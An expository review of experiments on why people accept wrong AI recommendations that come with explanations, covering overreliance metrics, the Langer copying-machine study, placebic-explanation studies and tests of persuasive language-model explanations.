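# Cognitive biases as an explanation of blind deference to AI, and the evidence from human-to-human advice

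## AI advice, explanations and the measurement of overreliance

In AI-advised decision making, a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, a radiologist reads a mammogram alongside a suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default. The hope is that the person will catch the system's mistakes. Experiments testing this became much more common from about 2020. In many of them, participants accepted a large share of the wrong recommendations, even when the system gave reasons that should have exposed the error.

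Researchers disagree about why people overrely on AI advice that comes with an explanation. A common account is that cognitive biases, the systematic errors that come from mental shortcuts, lead people to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and stop checking the advice. Critics reply that people also get explanations from one another, and that those explanations can improve decisions, so a general weakness for explanations can't fully explain the overreliance. Judging this dispute requires knowing what the experiments measure, which is less than words like "blind" suggest.

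### The standard experiment

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes the usual procedure in studies of AI advice. A participant sees a case, an AI's recommendation and possibly an explanation, and then decides. Typically one group gets the recommendation alone and another gets it with an explanation. Sometimes a third group works without any AI. The researchers know the right answers and where the AI is wrong, often because they planted the errors.

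In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked participants to pick the true exit of a maze from four possible exits. Participants practised alone, then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had got it right. In the version with small and medium mazes, they then solved thirty test mazes without feedback. The AI was simulated and named the wrong exit in six of the thirty, at random points in the sequence. Half of the participants saw only the named exit. The other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the mistake.

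The same design works with professionals. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining forty, twelve were wrong. But of the 22 studies of this kind that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 had recruited novices, mostly crowd workers.

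Studies also differ in when the advice appears. Some show it together with the case, while others use the judge-advisor system, a design from research on human advice in which a "judge" answers, receives advice, and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer first and four showed the advice from the start (some did both).

### Kinds of explanation

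An explanation, in this literature, is whatever the adviser gives in support of a recommendation. The main kinds look quite different on the screen:

- Feature importance marks the parts of the case that weighed most in the recommendation. In an example from Fok and Weld, a system rates a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, although the review ends by calling the film terrible.
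- Similar examples show the person comparable cases with known answers, such as labelled photographs of birds that resemble the one in question.
- A counterfactual names a change that would have altered the recommendation: with a higher income, this applicant would have got the loan.
- A written reason, or rationale, argues for the answer in ordinary language, for instance by saying why option B on a logic test follows from the passage.
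- A source passage points to evidence. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, the system answers "Ulm" and marks the sentence in a biographical article that gives his birthplace.
- A worked path lays out the steps to the answer, like the highlighted route through the maze, or the same route in words ("left, up, right").

Many experiments compare these kinds of explanation. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, compared feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and a combination of the two. However, the kind of explanation is at best a rough guide to whether reading it will settle the question. The film review and the Einstein article both come with highlighted text, but reading that text is enough only for the Einstein article.

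Explanations can also differ in faithfulness, which is whether they report what produced the recommendation. A chatbot can write a fluent reason that had no part in how it reached its answer.

### Overreliance, underreliance and complementary performance

Take one invented participant in the maze experiment, with thirty decisions and an AI that is wrong on six.

| | Participant accepts the advice | Participant rejects the advice |
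|---|---|---|
| AI right (24 mazes) | 21 | 3 |
| AI wrong (6 mazes) | 4 | 2 |

Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the person accepts, here 4 of 6, or 67%. Underreliance is the share of correct recommendations that the person rejects, here 3 of 24, or 12.5%. Because only 6 recommendations were wrong, a different decision on one of those mazes would change this participant's overreliance score by 17 points.

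Appropriate reliance, in the most common definition, means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, which this participant did 23 times. (Fok and Weld call that "outcome-graded" reliance and prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which deferring is appropriate whenever the AI is likelier than the person to be right.)

Complementary performance is a stricter test, because it requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone. The AI alone solves 24 of the 30 mazes, or 80%. People working alone in the pilot studies of Vasconcelos and colleagues averaged 83.5%. Suppose the participant would do about as well alone, and finds the true exit in both mazes where they turned down bad advice. The pair still scores 23 of 30, or 77%, which is less than either would score alone.

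The 67% can include mistakes that people would have made without the AI and that happened to match its wrong answer. With four exits, a participant who guesses at random will match the AI's wrong answer, and so count as overrelying, 25% of the time. With a yes-or-no question the figure would be 50%, which is one reason Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes with four exits. A control group that sees no advice is another safeguard, because the difference between the two groups measures the effect of the advice. In *AI Knows Best* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people who saw no AI suggestions also gave some of the AI's wrong answers, though significantly fewer than people who saw them.

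Asking for a first answer deals with the problem more directly. Suppose the maze participant had answered before seeing the advice, and had chosen the true exit in five of the six mazes where the AI was wrong. In the remaining one they had already picked the AI's wrong exit. Of the four acceptances, then, only three were switches from right to wrong. Max Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this idea, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces them:

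- Relative AI reliance = (cases where the person moved from a wrong first answer to the AI's correct one) ÷ (all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right).
- Relative self-reliance = (cases where the person kept a correct answer against wrong advice) ÷ (all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong).

The participant's relative self-reliance is 2 out of 5, or 40%, so wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer 60% of the time, compared with 67% on the simpler measure. This measure excludes the sixth maze because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree. For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who first says 100, hears 140 and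 settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

None of these has become the standard. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the simple definition, ten that used Schemmer's, and two that used a third scheme, so "overreliance" may refer to different events in different papers. Asking for a first answer also has a drawback, because it makes everyone think before the advice arrives, which researchers also test as a remedy for overreliance.

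Overreliance is even harder to measure with chatbots. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts the advice, and that a user can adopt part of an answer and discard the rest.

### How better accuracy can hide deference

Suppose people are right 60% of the time on their own at some task, and the AI is right 90% of the time. Anyone who agrees with the AI every time will score 90%, a gain of 30 percentage points, without checking any of its answers.

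Milder cases are harder to spot. If a person follows the AI in a share *s* of cases, picked without regard to the case, and uses their own judgement in the rest, their accuracy is 0.9*s* + 0.6(1 − *s*), which rises steadily with *s*. If adding explanations raises *s* from 50% to 80%, accuracy rises from 75% to 84%, and a researcher might well report that explanations help people decide. But people are only following the AI more often, and are no better at telling when it is wrong. If the question has two possible answers, and people's own mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, overreliance also rises, from 70% to 88%.

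Fok and Weld point to a group of studies in which explanations raised accuracy. In all of them, the AI was much better than the participants, and participants working with the AI never outperformed the AI alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues say this kind of result might reflect either understanding or blind trust in a superior system.

The remedy is to match the AI's accuracy to the person's. If each is right 80% of the time, choosing between their answers at random also gives 80%, however often the AI's answer is chosen, so people can improve only by telling good advice from bad. For this reason, Vasconcelos and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 80%, close to what people achieved alone.

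How often people follow the AI is by itself a very poor measure of how good their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. Their decisions are 100% accurate if they override exactly the wrong recommendations, but 33.3% accurate if they override only correct ones.

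Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, formalize this distinction. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when their own answer differs from the AI's. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision maker who knows, for each case, which of the two answers has the higher expected score. The shortfall consists of reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. For example, if the AI is right in six of ten disagreements on yes-or-no questions, a participant who sides with it six times has the ideal reliance level. But if the AI is right in only four of those six cases, the participant gets six of the ten questions right, the same as if they had followed the AI every time.

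Guo and colleagues reanalysed a well-known experiment with law-school admission questions and found that nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but correcting that alone would have helped them very little. So people with a high overreliance rate may trust the AI about the right amount overall but be unable to tell when it fails.

### Blind deference is a process

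Blind deference means accepting advice without checking it. It describes what a person does before answering, whereas overreliance describes the resulting answers, so either can occur without the other. A participant who traces the highlighted route but misses the spot where it crosses a wall gets the same overreliance score as one who never looked at the maze. Someone who accepts 24 correct recommendations without reading them has deferred blindly 24 times but has not added to their overreliance. Blind deference may be sensible when the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 60%.

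Much of the literature infers how people made a decision from its outcome. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, object that outcome measures cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". They planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks, scrolling and copying of 77 people who used it to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Some behaviour associated with high overreliance looks blind, such as pasting in whole sections with little editing. But the heavy overreliers also included people who hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions before accepting the error, so their reliance was not blind.

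Other researchers have also begun to record whether people check AI advice. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logged whether people opened the links in a chatbot's answer or searched the web for themselves. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) tracked the gaze of people reading chest X-rays, and distinguished cases where they adopted wrong advice without verifying it from cases where they verified it and then rejected it. Gaze is imperfect evidence of checking, because people can look straight at something and miss it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) cites experiments in which participants followed a faulty aid even though they had opened enough information to see that it was wrong.

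Without such records, researchers have to argue from patterns in the answers. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reported a 2025 experiment with an aid that recommended manoeuvres to the left or right. Participants complied 75.3% of the time when the aid was correct and 56.6% when it was wrong, and the paper took the gap as a sign that they were not simply following blindly. That is a fair reading for the group as a whole, but the averages would look the same if some participants accepted every recommendation and the others checked carefully.

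### The puzzle

Explanations have often failed to make people question wrong AI advice, and the problem persists with newer systems. They were expected to help because a wrong answer should come with a bad reason, and people who noticed the bad reason would look harder at the answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model increased reliance largely on the trials where the AI was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they made reliance more appropriate overall but did not lead people to reject wrong advice more often.

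There are three main accounts of why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance in experiments on AI advice. On the heuristic account, the mere presence of an explanation triggers mental shortcuts that raise trust, regardless of its content. Vasconcelos and colleagues defend a cost-benefit account, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and skip the check when it takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the recommendation, and that most of the explanations in these experiments did not.

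## How the mere presence of an explanation is supposed to produce trust

The heuristic account is based on dual-process theory, which Vasconcelos and colleagues credit to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. According to the theory, people think in two ways. System 1 is fast, automatic and mostly unconscious, and it relies on heuristics, or mental shortcuts. System 2 is slow, deliberate and effortful. People need the shortcuts, despite the biases they cause, because reasoning everything through would take far too long.

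System 2 can override System 1, and many judgements are a mixture of the two. Experts are prone to cognitive biases too. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put diagnostic error in medicine at around 10–15% and trace 75% of those errors to cognitive factors. So if the account is right, it should apply to radiologists as well as to crowd workers.

The hope that people will notice a bad reason and question the answer relies on them using System 2. On the heuristic account, System 1 usually responds before System 2 does, so the person notices that there is an explanation, feels reassured and doesn't examine it.

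### Four routes from an explanation to trust

Researchers have proposed at least four ways an explanation's mere presence could produce trust: the explanation acts as a cue of competence, the recommendation acts as an anchor, the explanation feeds confirmation bias, or people avoid the effort of checking. Papers often mention several of these together, but the mechanisms have different triggers and lead to different predictions. Suppose a loan officer opens an applicant's file and sees the recommendation "refuse", with a bar chart showing that a short credit history weighed most.

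The competence cue is the simplest mechanism. People who can give a reason for what they say have often thought about it, so in daily life a reason is a fair sign of competence. Anything that looks like a reason can trigger the same inference. The loan officer sees the chart, concludes that the system is competent, and accepts "refuse" without taking in what the bars mean. If explanations work this way, an empty explanation should raise trust about as much as a good one, and acceptance should rise by similar amounts for right and wrong advice.

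Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust too little. It happens when a recommendation arrives before the person has formed a view. An officer who would have called this applicant a moderate risk starts from "refuse" instead and doesn't move far enough away from it. The bias should therefore shrink when people answer before they see the advice. But a recommendation without an explanation is an anchor too, so anchoring can explain why people overrely on AI advice in general, but not why an explanation would increase that overreliance. It could do so only if the explanation strengthens the anchor, perhaps by giving the officer a ready-made case for refusal. Fok and Weld suggest something like this for explanations that people see before they can decide for themselves.

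Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and give more credit to, whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Fok and Weld describe how it might affect someone reading a feature-importance explanation. If the highlighted features fit the person's intuitions, the person takes this as confirmation. If they don't, the person often finds it easier to explain the mismatch away than to question the advice.

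Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, show the explanations for two of a model's low-confidence predictions, from a task in which people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In both, marital status was the main reason for predicting a high income. That reason is sensible, but it would often appear whether or not the model was confident, so anyone who checked only that the main reason made sense would have learned almost nothing about whether to trust the prediction.

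If confirmation bias is at work, explanations should raise acceptance most when their content agrees with what people already believe. That makes it an odd fit for a claim about the *mere presence* of an explanation, yet Fok and Weld name it as the most notable of the fallacies behind the mere-presence effect.

The mental-effort account starts from the observation that people are "satisficers", who stop thinking once they have done what seems like enough. They defer to avoid the work of checking. Our loan officer has forty more files to get through, and comparing the chart with the file would take about as long as judging the application from scratch. The account predicts more deference when checking is hard and less when a correct answer pays well. As with anchoring, though, people could avoid the same effort by accepting a recommendation that had no explanation. The explanation must therefore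 add something, such as a feeling that the reasoning has already been done and needn't be repeated. The cost-benefit account also assumes that people dislike effort, but treats deference as a choice that responds to incentives rather than a default.

The heuristic account is most convincing when these routes work together. The officer sees "refuse" and starts from that answer. The chart makes the system look competent. The officer glances at the longest bar, sees that it is credit history, and finds that plausible. Looking further would take effort, so the officer opens the next file without comparing the chart with the application. This would explain why an explanation can make people accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice. It also fits the finding that cognitive forcing, which makes people think before or while they use the advice, reduces overreliance.

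But only one of the four, the competence cue, implies that the content of an explanation doesn't matter. To test this, researchers need an explanation with no content.

### The copying-machine experiment

The best-known test took place at a library copying machine. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, suspected that much behaviour that looks thoughtful follows a script, a familiar sequence that people run through without attending to the details. In the script for small favours, people comply with a request if it comes with anything worded as a reason.

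The experimenters approached 120 adults at the City University of New York just as they were about to pay for their copies, and asked to use the machine first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". A third group heard "because I have to make copies", which has the form of a reason but adds no information, since everyone at a copier has to make copies. Langer and colleagues called this placebic information. They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

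| Share who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The experiment that inspired the heuristic account also showed its main limitation. The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but made no difference when it was large. Langer and colleagues had predicted both results, arguing that a large request gives people a motive to attend to what the words mean.

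Later retellings often leave the limitation out. In 2009 the linguist Mark Liberman pointed out, in Language Log's *Generalization and truth*, that Kahneman had left it out of the published version of his Nobel lecture. Kahneman wrote that people rejected plain requests and accepted almost any request with the general form of an explanation. But people granted 37.5% of the plain requests and refused half of the placebic ones, including 76% of those that asked for a large favour.

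The groups were also very small. The famous rise in compliance from 60% to 93% was a rise from nine people out of fifteen to fourteen out of fifteen. In *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman calculated the uncertainties. For small favours, the empty reason raised compliance by 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, which is just over the usual threshold for statistical significance. Across all favours, the gain was 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. The claim that empty reasons work better for small favours than for large ones depends on a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19. So the experiment gives some evidence that an empty reason can work for small favours, and rather weak evidence that its effect depends on the size of the favour.

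The result has other possible explanations. Liberman notes that the plain request was shorter than the other two, and that when someone gave such a silly reason, people may have granted a small favour out of pity, bemusement or a reluctance to argue. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypothesis.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, tried a partial replication with different wording. In a study of 82 people at copying machines, fewer complied when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than "because I feel really sick". Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, also found less compliance with reasons like "I don't want to wait", and neither reproduced the original result. Folkes concluded that people do listen to reasons. That seems right for bad reasons, but it doesn't quite settle the question of empty ones, because "I don't want to wait" may annoy people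 in a way that "I have to make copies" does not. Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". Gelman says this is a much weaker message than most readers have taken from the experiment.

A less famous experiment in the 1978 paper bears on who should be susceptible. Langer and colleagues posted a pointless five-question survey to 40 physicians and 40 people picked from the Manhattan telephone directory. Some cover letters followed what the researchers considered the usual conventions (a signed request or an unsigned demand), and others broke them. Physicians returned 55% of the surveys with a conventional letter and 32% of the others. The pattern reversed for people from the directory, who returned 20% and 37%, respectively. Langer and colleagues inferred that scripts come from experience, and that physicians had more experience of this kind of letter.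 If the same holds for AI advice, people might learn to accept explained recommendations without scrutiny only after months of seeing them, and an experiment on newcomers could miss the effect. With so few people in each group, the evidence is only suggestive.

Even a solid result at the copying machine would support the heuristic account only by analogy. Letting a stranger go first is a courtesy that delays the person at the machine by a few minutes. That choice has no correct answer and doesn't require believing anything, whereas the loan officer has to judge whether a claim is true.

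### Empty explanations from an app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, which they believed was the first user study of the question. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to use a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan a day's meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least, and preferred to eat something else as long as this didn't affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

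Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw placebic ones; for example, the app asked for the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real explanations of how the app used those details to work out calories and nutritional values, and of how certain a recommendation was. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about trust and understanding.

| Number of people, out of 10 | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
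|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight of the ten people who saw placebic explanations agreed that the explanations had made the algorithm more understandable. The content of the explanations still seems to have mattered, because six people in the real-explanation group *strongly* agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group. Eiband and colleagues reported the results only descriptively because the groups were so small. For the choice of salad, a gap as large as zero against four would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the explanations made no difference.

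The salad choices raise a more serious difficulty. The placebic text at that point said that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the only reason it gave was that the algorithm had calculated this. Even without a real explanation, that claim was relevant, because the mother was willing to eat salad if avoiding it would affect her results. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. Three others said they knew the salad was supposed to give a better result but didn't want to disregard her preferences. In the group without explanations, all ten cited her dislike of salad. So the extra salad choices may have been a sensible response to a claim people couldn't check, rather than a response to the mere form of a reason.

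The experiment also had no wrong recommendations, since the salad was a matter of weighing preferences, so it could measure trust and compliance but not overreliance. Eiband and colleagues recommended that future studies include a group with placebic explanations alongside the usual group with none, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether an effect comes from an explanation's content or its mere presence. They also wanted the test repeated with high-risk decisions, such as medical ones, which would correspond to Langer's large favour.

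Two other experiments suggest that the mere presence of an explanation is not enough to build trust. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that were either meaningful to humans or weak. People who saw the weak explanations significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, which should not have happened if presence alone built trust.

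Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested what they call bogus explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI reached its answer. Participants judged whether a song had been a winner or a loser at the Eurovision Song Contest. They tended to follow their own intuition, and fewer people followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. Unlike an empty placebo explanation, a bogus one gives people something to agree or disagree with, which should, if anything, have made it more persuasive. People may have followed the AI less because a specific reason about a song led them to compare it with their own taste.

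### Where the claim about mere presence comes from

Papers on AI advice often overstate the evidence that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust. They present this as an established finding, but the studies they cite give it much weaker support.

Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the claim that the mere presence of an explanation produces trust to two papers. In one of them, Zhang and colleagues tested explanations on only nine people, who switched to the AI's answer about as often as people who saw no explanation (p = 0.66). A null result from so few people is not evidence for or against the claim. Vasconcelos and colleagues later list the same paper among those that found no significant effect of explanations on trust. Zhang and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it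 was right or wrong. Perhaps later authors had this discussion in mind.

The other paper, *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?* by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, describes an experiment without explanations. Thirty people played quality inspectors in a glass factory. A red light warned them when a glass might be faulty, and they learned after each decision whether they had been right. They inspected thirty glasses with each of seven versions of the system, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. Within about five glasses, their trust in each version corresponded to its accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that people judge reliability rather well when they get feedback, not that they trust a system on superficial grounds.

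Fok and Weld's longer list includes the same two papers, as well as Wang and colleagues (2019), Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and Kim and colleagues (2022). They cite Eiband and colleagues for the stronger claim that explanations can raise trust whatever their quality. Fok and Weld also cite the Wang and Buçinca papers as evidence of anchoring, as do Vasconcelos and colleagues, but anchoring is a different mechanism with different predictions.

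Experiments in which real explanations raised agreement with wrong advice, like Lai and Tan's, are better evidence that explanations can mislead. But they can't isolate the effect of an explanation's mere presence, because people might have accepted the wrong advice after reading the explanation and finding it convincing. The direct evidence that presence alone builds trust comes mainly from the placebo experiments, and the one by Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group.

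### A strong and a weak version

The phrase "mere presence" covers two quite different claims. According to the strong version, an explanation always raises trust, whatever it contains. Any of the following would refute it:

- An empty explanation raises trust no more than having no explanation.
- A poor explanation lowers trust.
- A good explanation reliably raises trust more than an empty one.

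The existing evidence goes against the strong version. Langer's placebic reason did not make people more likely to grant large favours, and Nourani and colleagues found that weak explanations made a system seem less accurate than it was. Few researchers would defend the strong version. Langer and colleagues never held it, and Fok and Weld write only that explanations *can* increase trust. It appears mostly in summaries, which tend to omit the qualifier "sometimes".

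The weak version is that an explanation's presence raises trust when people are not motivated to check the advice, or not able to. This is what Langer and colleagues actually proposed, carried over to AI, and it is much more plausible. These results would count against it:

- People with little at stake accept advice with an empty explanation no more often than advice with none.
- People with little at stake accept advice much more often with a good explanation than with an empty one, which would mean that they are reading it after all.
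- An empty explanation has just as much effect on people who have a strong motive to check and an easy way to do so.

The weak version can be made to fit any result. If an empty explanation raises trust, one can say the participants were on autopilot, and if it doesn't, that they were paying attention. Langer's reply to Folkes, that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not", has this problem. To test the claim, researchers have to decide in advance who is motivated and able to check, for instance by setting the reward for a correct answer, or record whether people check.

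The weak heuristic account is also close to the cost-benefit account, since both predict less deference when more is at stake. But they make different predictions about empty explanations, such as "Because the algorithm calculated it," which don't make a recommendation any easier to check. The cost-benefit account predicts that an empty explanation will produce as much overreliance as a bare recommendation, unless people take it as a sign that the AI is more accurate. The weak heuristic account predicts that it will increase overreliance among people with little at stake, and that this effect will disappear as the stakes rise.

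An experiment could test this by giving people right and wrong advice with no explanation, an empty one or a real one, at low and high stakes. It would have to be large. In Langer's study of 120 people, the comparison between small and large favours had a standard error of 19 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points with the same design would take about fourteen times as many people, or roughly 1,700, if each made one decision. Studies of AI advice usually collect many decisions from each participant, so they could use fewer people.

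## Experiments in which explanations raised agreement with wrong AI advice

In several experiments, people accepted more wrong advice when it came with a real explanation than when they saw only the recommendation. At least three reactions could produce this result.

People may agree with wrong advice because the mere presence of an explanation reassures them, even if they don't read it. They may read it and find the argument convincing. Or they may try to check the recommendation and fail, either because they miss the error or because the explanation gives them nothing to check. Empty explanations would isolate the first effect, but very few experiments include them. An experiment needs stronger and weaker arguments for the same recommendation to isolate persuasion. It needs errors that a careful reader could find, and some record of whether people looked for them, to detect failed checks.

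### An AI no better than the people it advised

In the earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI was much more accurate than the people. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

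Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Crowd workers labelled 50 beer reviews or 50 Amazon book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone scored between 85% and 87% on the reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. They earned a bonus for scoring above 90% on the reviews, which was higher than they could score by always following the AI.

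Each condition had about 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, one version of the explanation highlighted only the words that supported the recommendation. Another also highlighted words that supported the opposite answer, and an "adaptive" version added these only when the AI's confidence was low.

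The experiment also included explanations that people wrote or chose. For each review, one of the researchers picked a short, convincing phrase to support each side. For the LSAT, the researchers found no automatic method that could produce a reasonable explanation, so they shortened the explanations in a preparation book to at most two sentences. The book explained only the correct answers, so the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong ones themselves, and LSAT participants read these when the AI was wrong.

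The AI's advice improved accuracy. On the beer reviews, people who saw the recommendation and its confidence scored 89%, against 82% for people working alone. But no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference not visible in the averages. Phrases chosen by a person worked no better than the AI's own highlights, although more people found them useful (53% against 38% on the beer reviews).

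The exception was the book reviews, where explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those errors without help and learned to trust the AI less. That is plausible, but everyone who worked on a task saw the same items, and the AI was wrong on only eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. The beer and book results could therefore differ because of which reviews the AI got wrong.

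The experiment included no empty explanations, so it can't rule out that participants were reacting to the mere presence of an explanation. But persuasion is a natural explanation for the LSAT result, since the researchers wrote the arguments for wrong answers to sound convincing. The participants' accounts suggest a different explanation for the reviews. Of those who saw explanations and described how they used the AI, 42% mentioned using the explanations. About 9% used the highlights to skim the text faster, and only 5% used them to check the AI's reasoning.

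If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, highlights that draw attention to the praise can easily mislead a reader who skims and never reaches the complaint. The reader would then have failed to check the advice because the explanation steered them away from the evidence. This account also fits a result from the pilot study, where highlighting words for both sides increased reliance on wrong advice less than highlighting words for one.

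### Confidence scores and reassurance

Earlier in 2020, Zhang and colleagues described how explanations were supposed to keep people from agreeing with wrong AI advice. When an AI is unsure, no feature of the case should stand out in the explanation, and this should make people more cautious. Their test of this idea was far too small to settle it. But in a separate experiment with 72 people, showing the AI's confidence led people to rely on it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low.

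People adjusted their behavior according to the number, so they were not accepting the advice blindly, but their accuracy did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowing when to distrust the AI is not enough if people lack the knowledge to correct its errors. So someone may notice a warning and still accept wrong advice because they have no better answer of their own.

If the presence of an explanation reassures people, it should also make them more confident in their final answers, but the evidence is mixed. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reported that people who received AI advice were slightly more confident than people who worked alone, but found no evidence that explanations raised confidence further.

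In a more recent experiment, people became more confident, but not more accurate, after seeing an AI's explanation. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

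Unlike most experiments, this design separates the effect of an explanation from the effect of the recommendation. The results show that people can become more confident in their answers without getting more of them right. But the explanations were real, either a written argument or a map of the influential parts of the image, so reading them could have caused the gain in confidence.

### Explanations written by language models

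Language models can argue fluently for almost any answer, so researchers can vary how persuasive an explanation is. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Laura Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a given income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group saw nothing else. The other groups also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could answer only once it was complete, which made it harder to skip.

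People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03). The increase fell just short of significance for the somewhat persuasive style and was not significant for the extreme style. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. These results matched neither of the researchers' predictions, which were that people would follow the AI more often as the explanations became more persuasive and that their accuracy would fall.

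Marusich and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that much of the extra reliance came when the AI was wrong, so this finding is weaker evidence than the overall rise. In further exploratory analyses, 30% of the people who saw only the prediction outperformed the AI, as did 31% in the neutral group and 23–24% in the two persuasive groups, but these differences were not significant.

The results count against a simple persuasion account, on which a stronger argument should produce more agreement. A plain explanation did at least as much as an emphatic one, which fits the idea that an explanation only needs to be present, but in that case the extreme explanations should have worked too. The researchers suggest that these may have put people off because the prompt produced exaggerated and manipulative language, which would mean that people read them. It's also possible that the styles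 had similar effects and only the neutral one happened to reach significance. A group given an empty explanation of the same length would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

Failed checks are less relevant here because participants had little to check. The table of facts didn't show whether a student passed, and the explanation was only an argument from the same facts. Participants could judge whether the argument was sensible, but a sensible argument could still lead to the wrong prediction.

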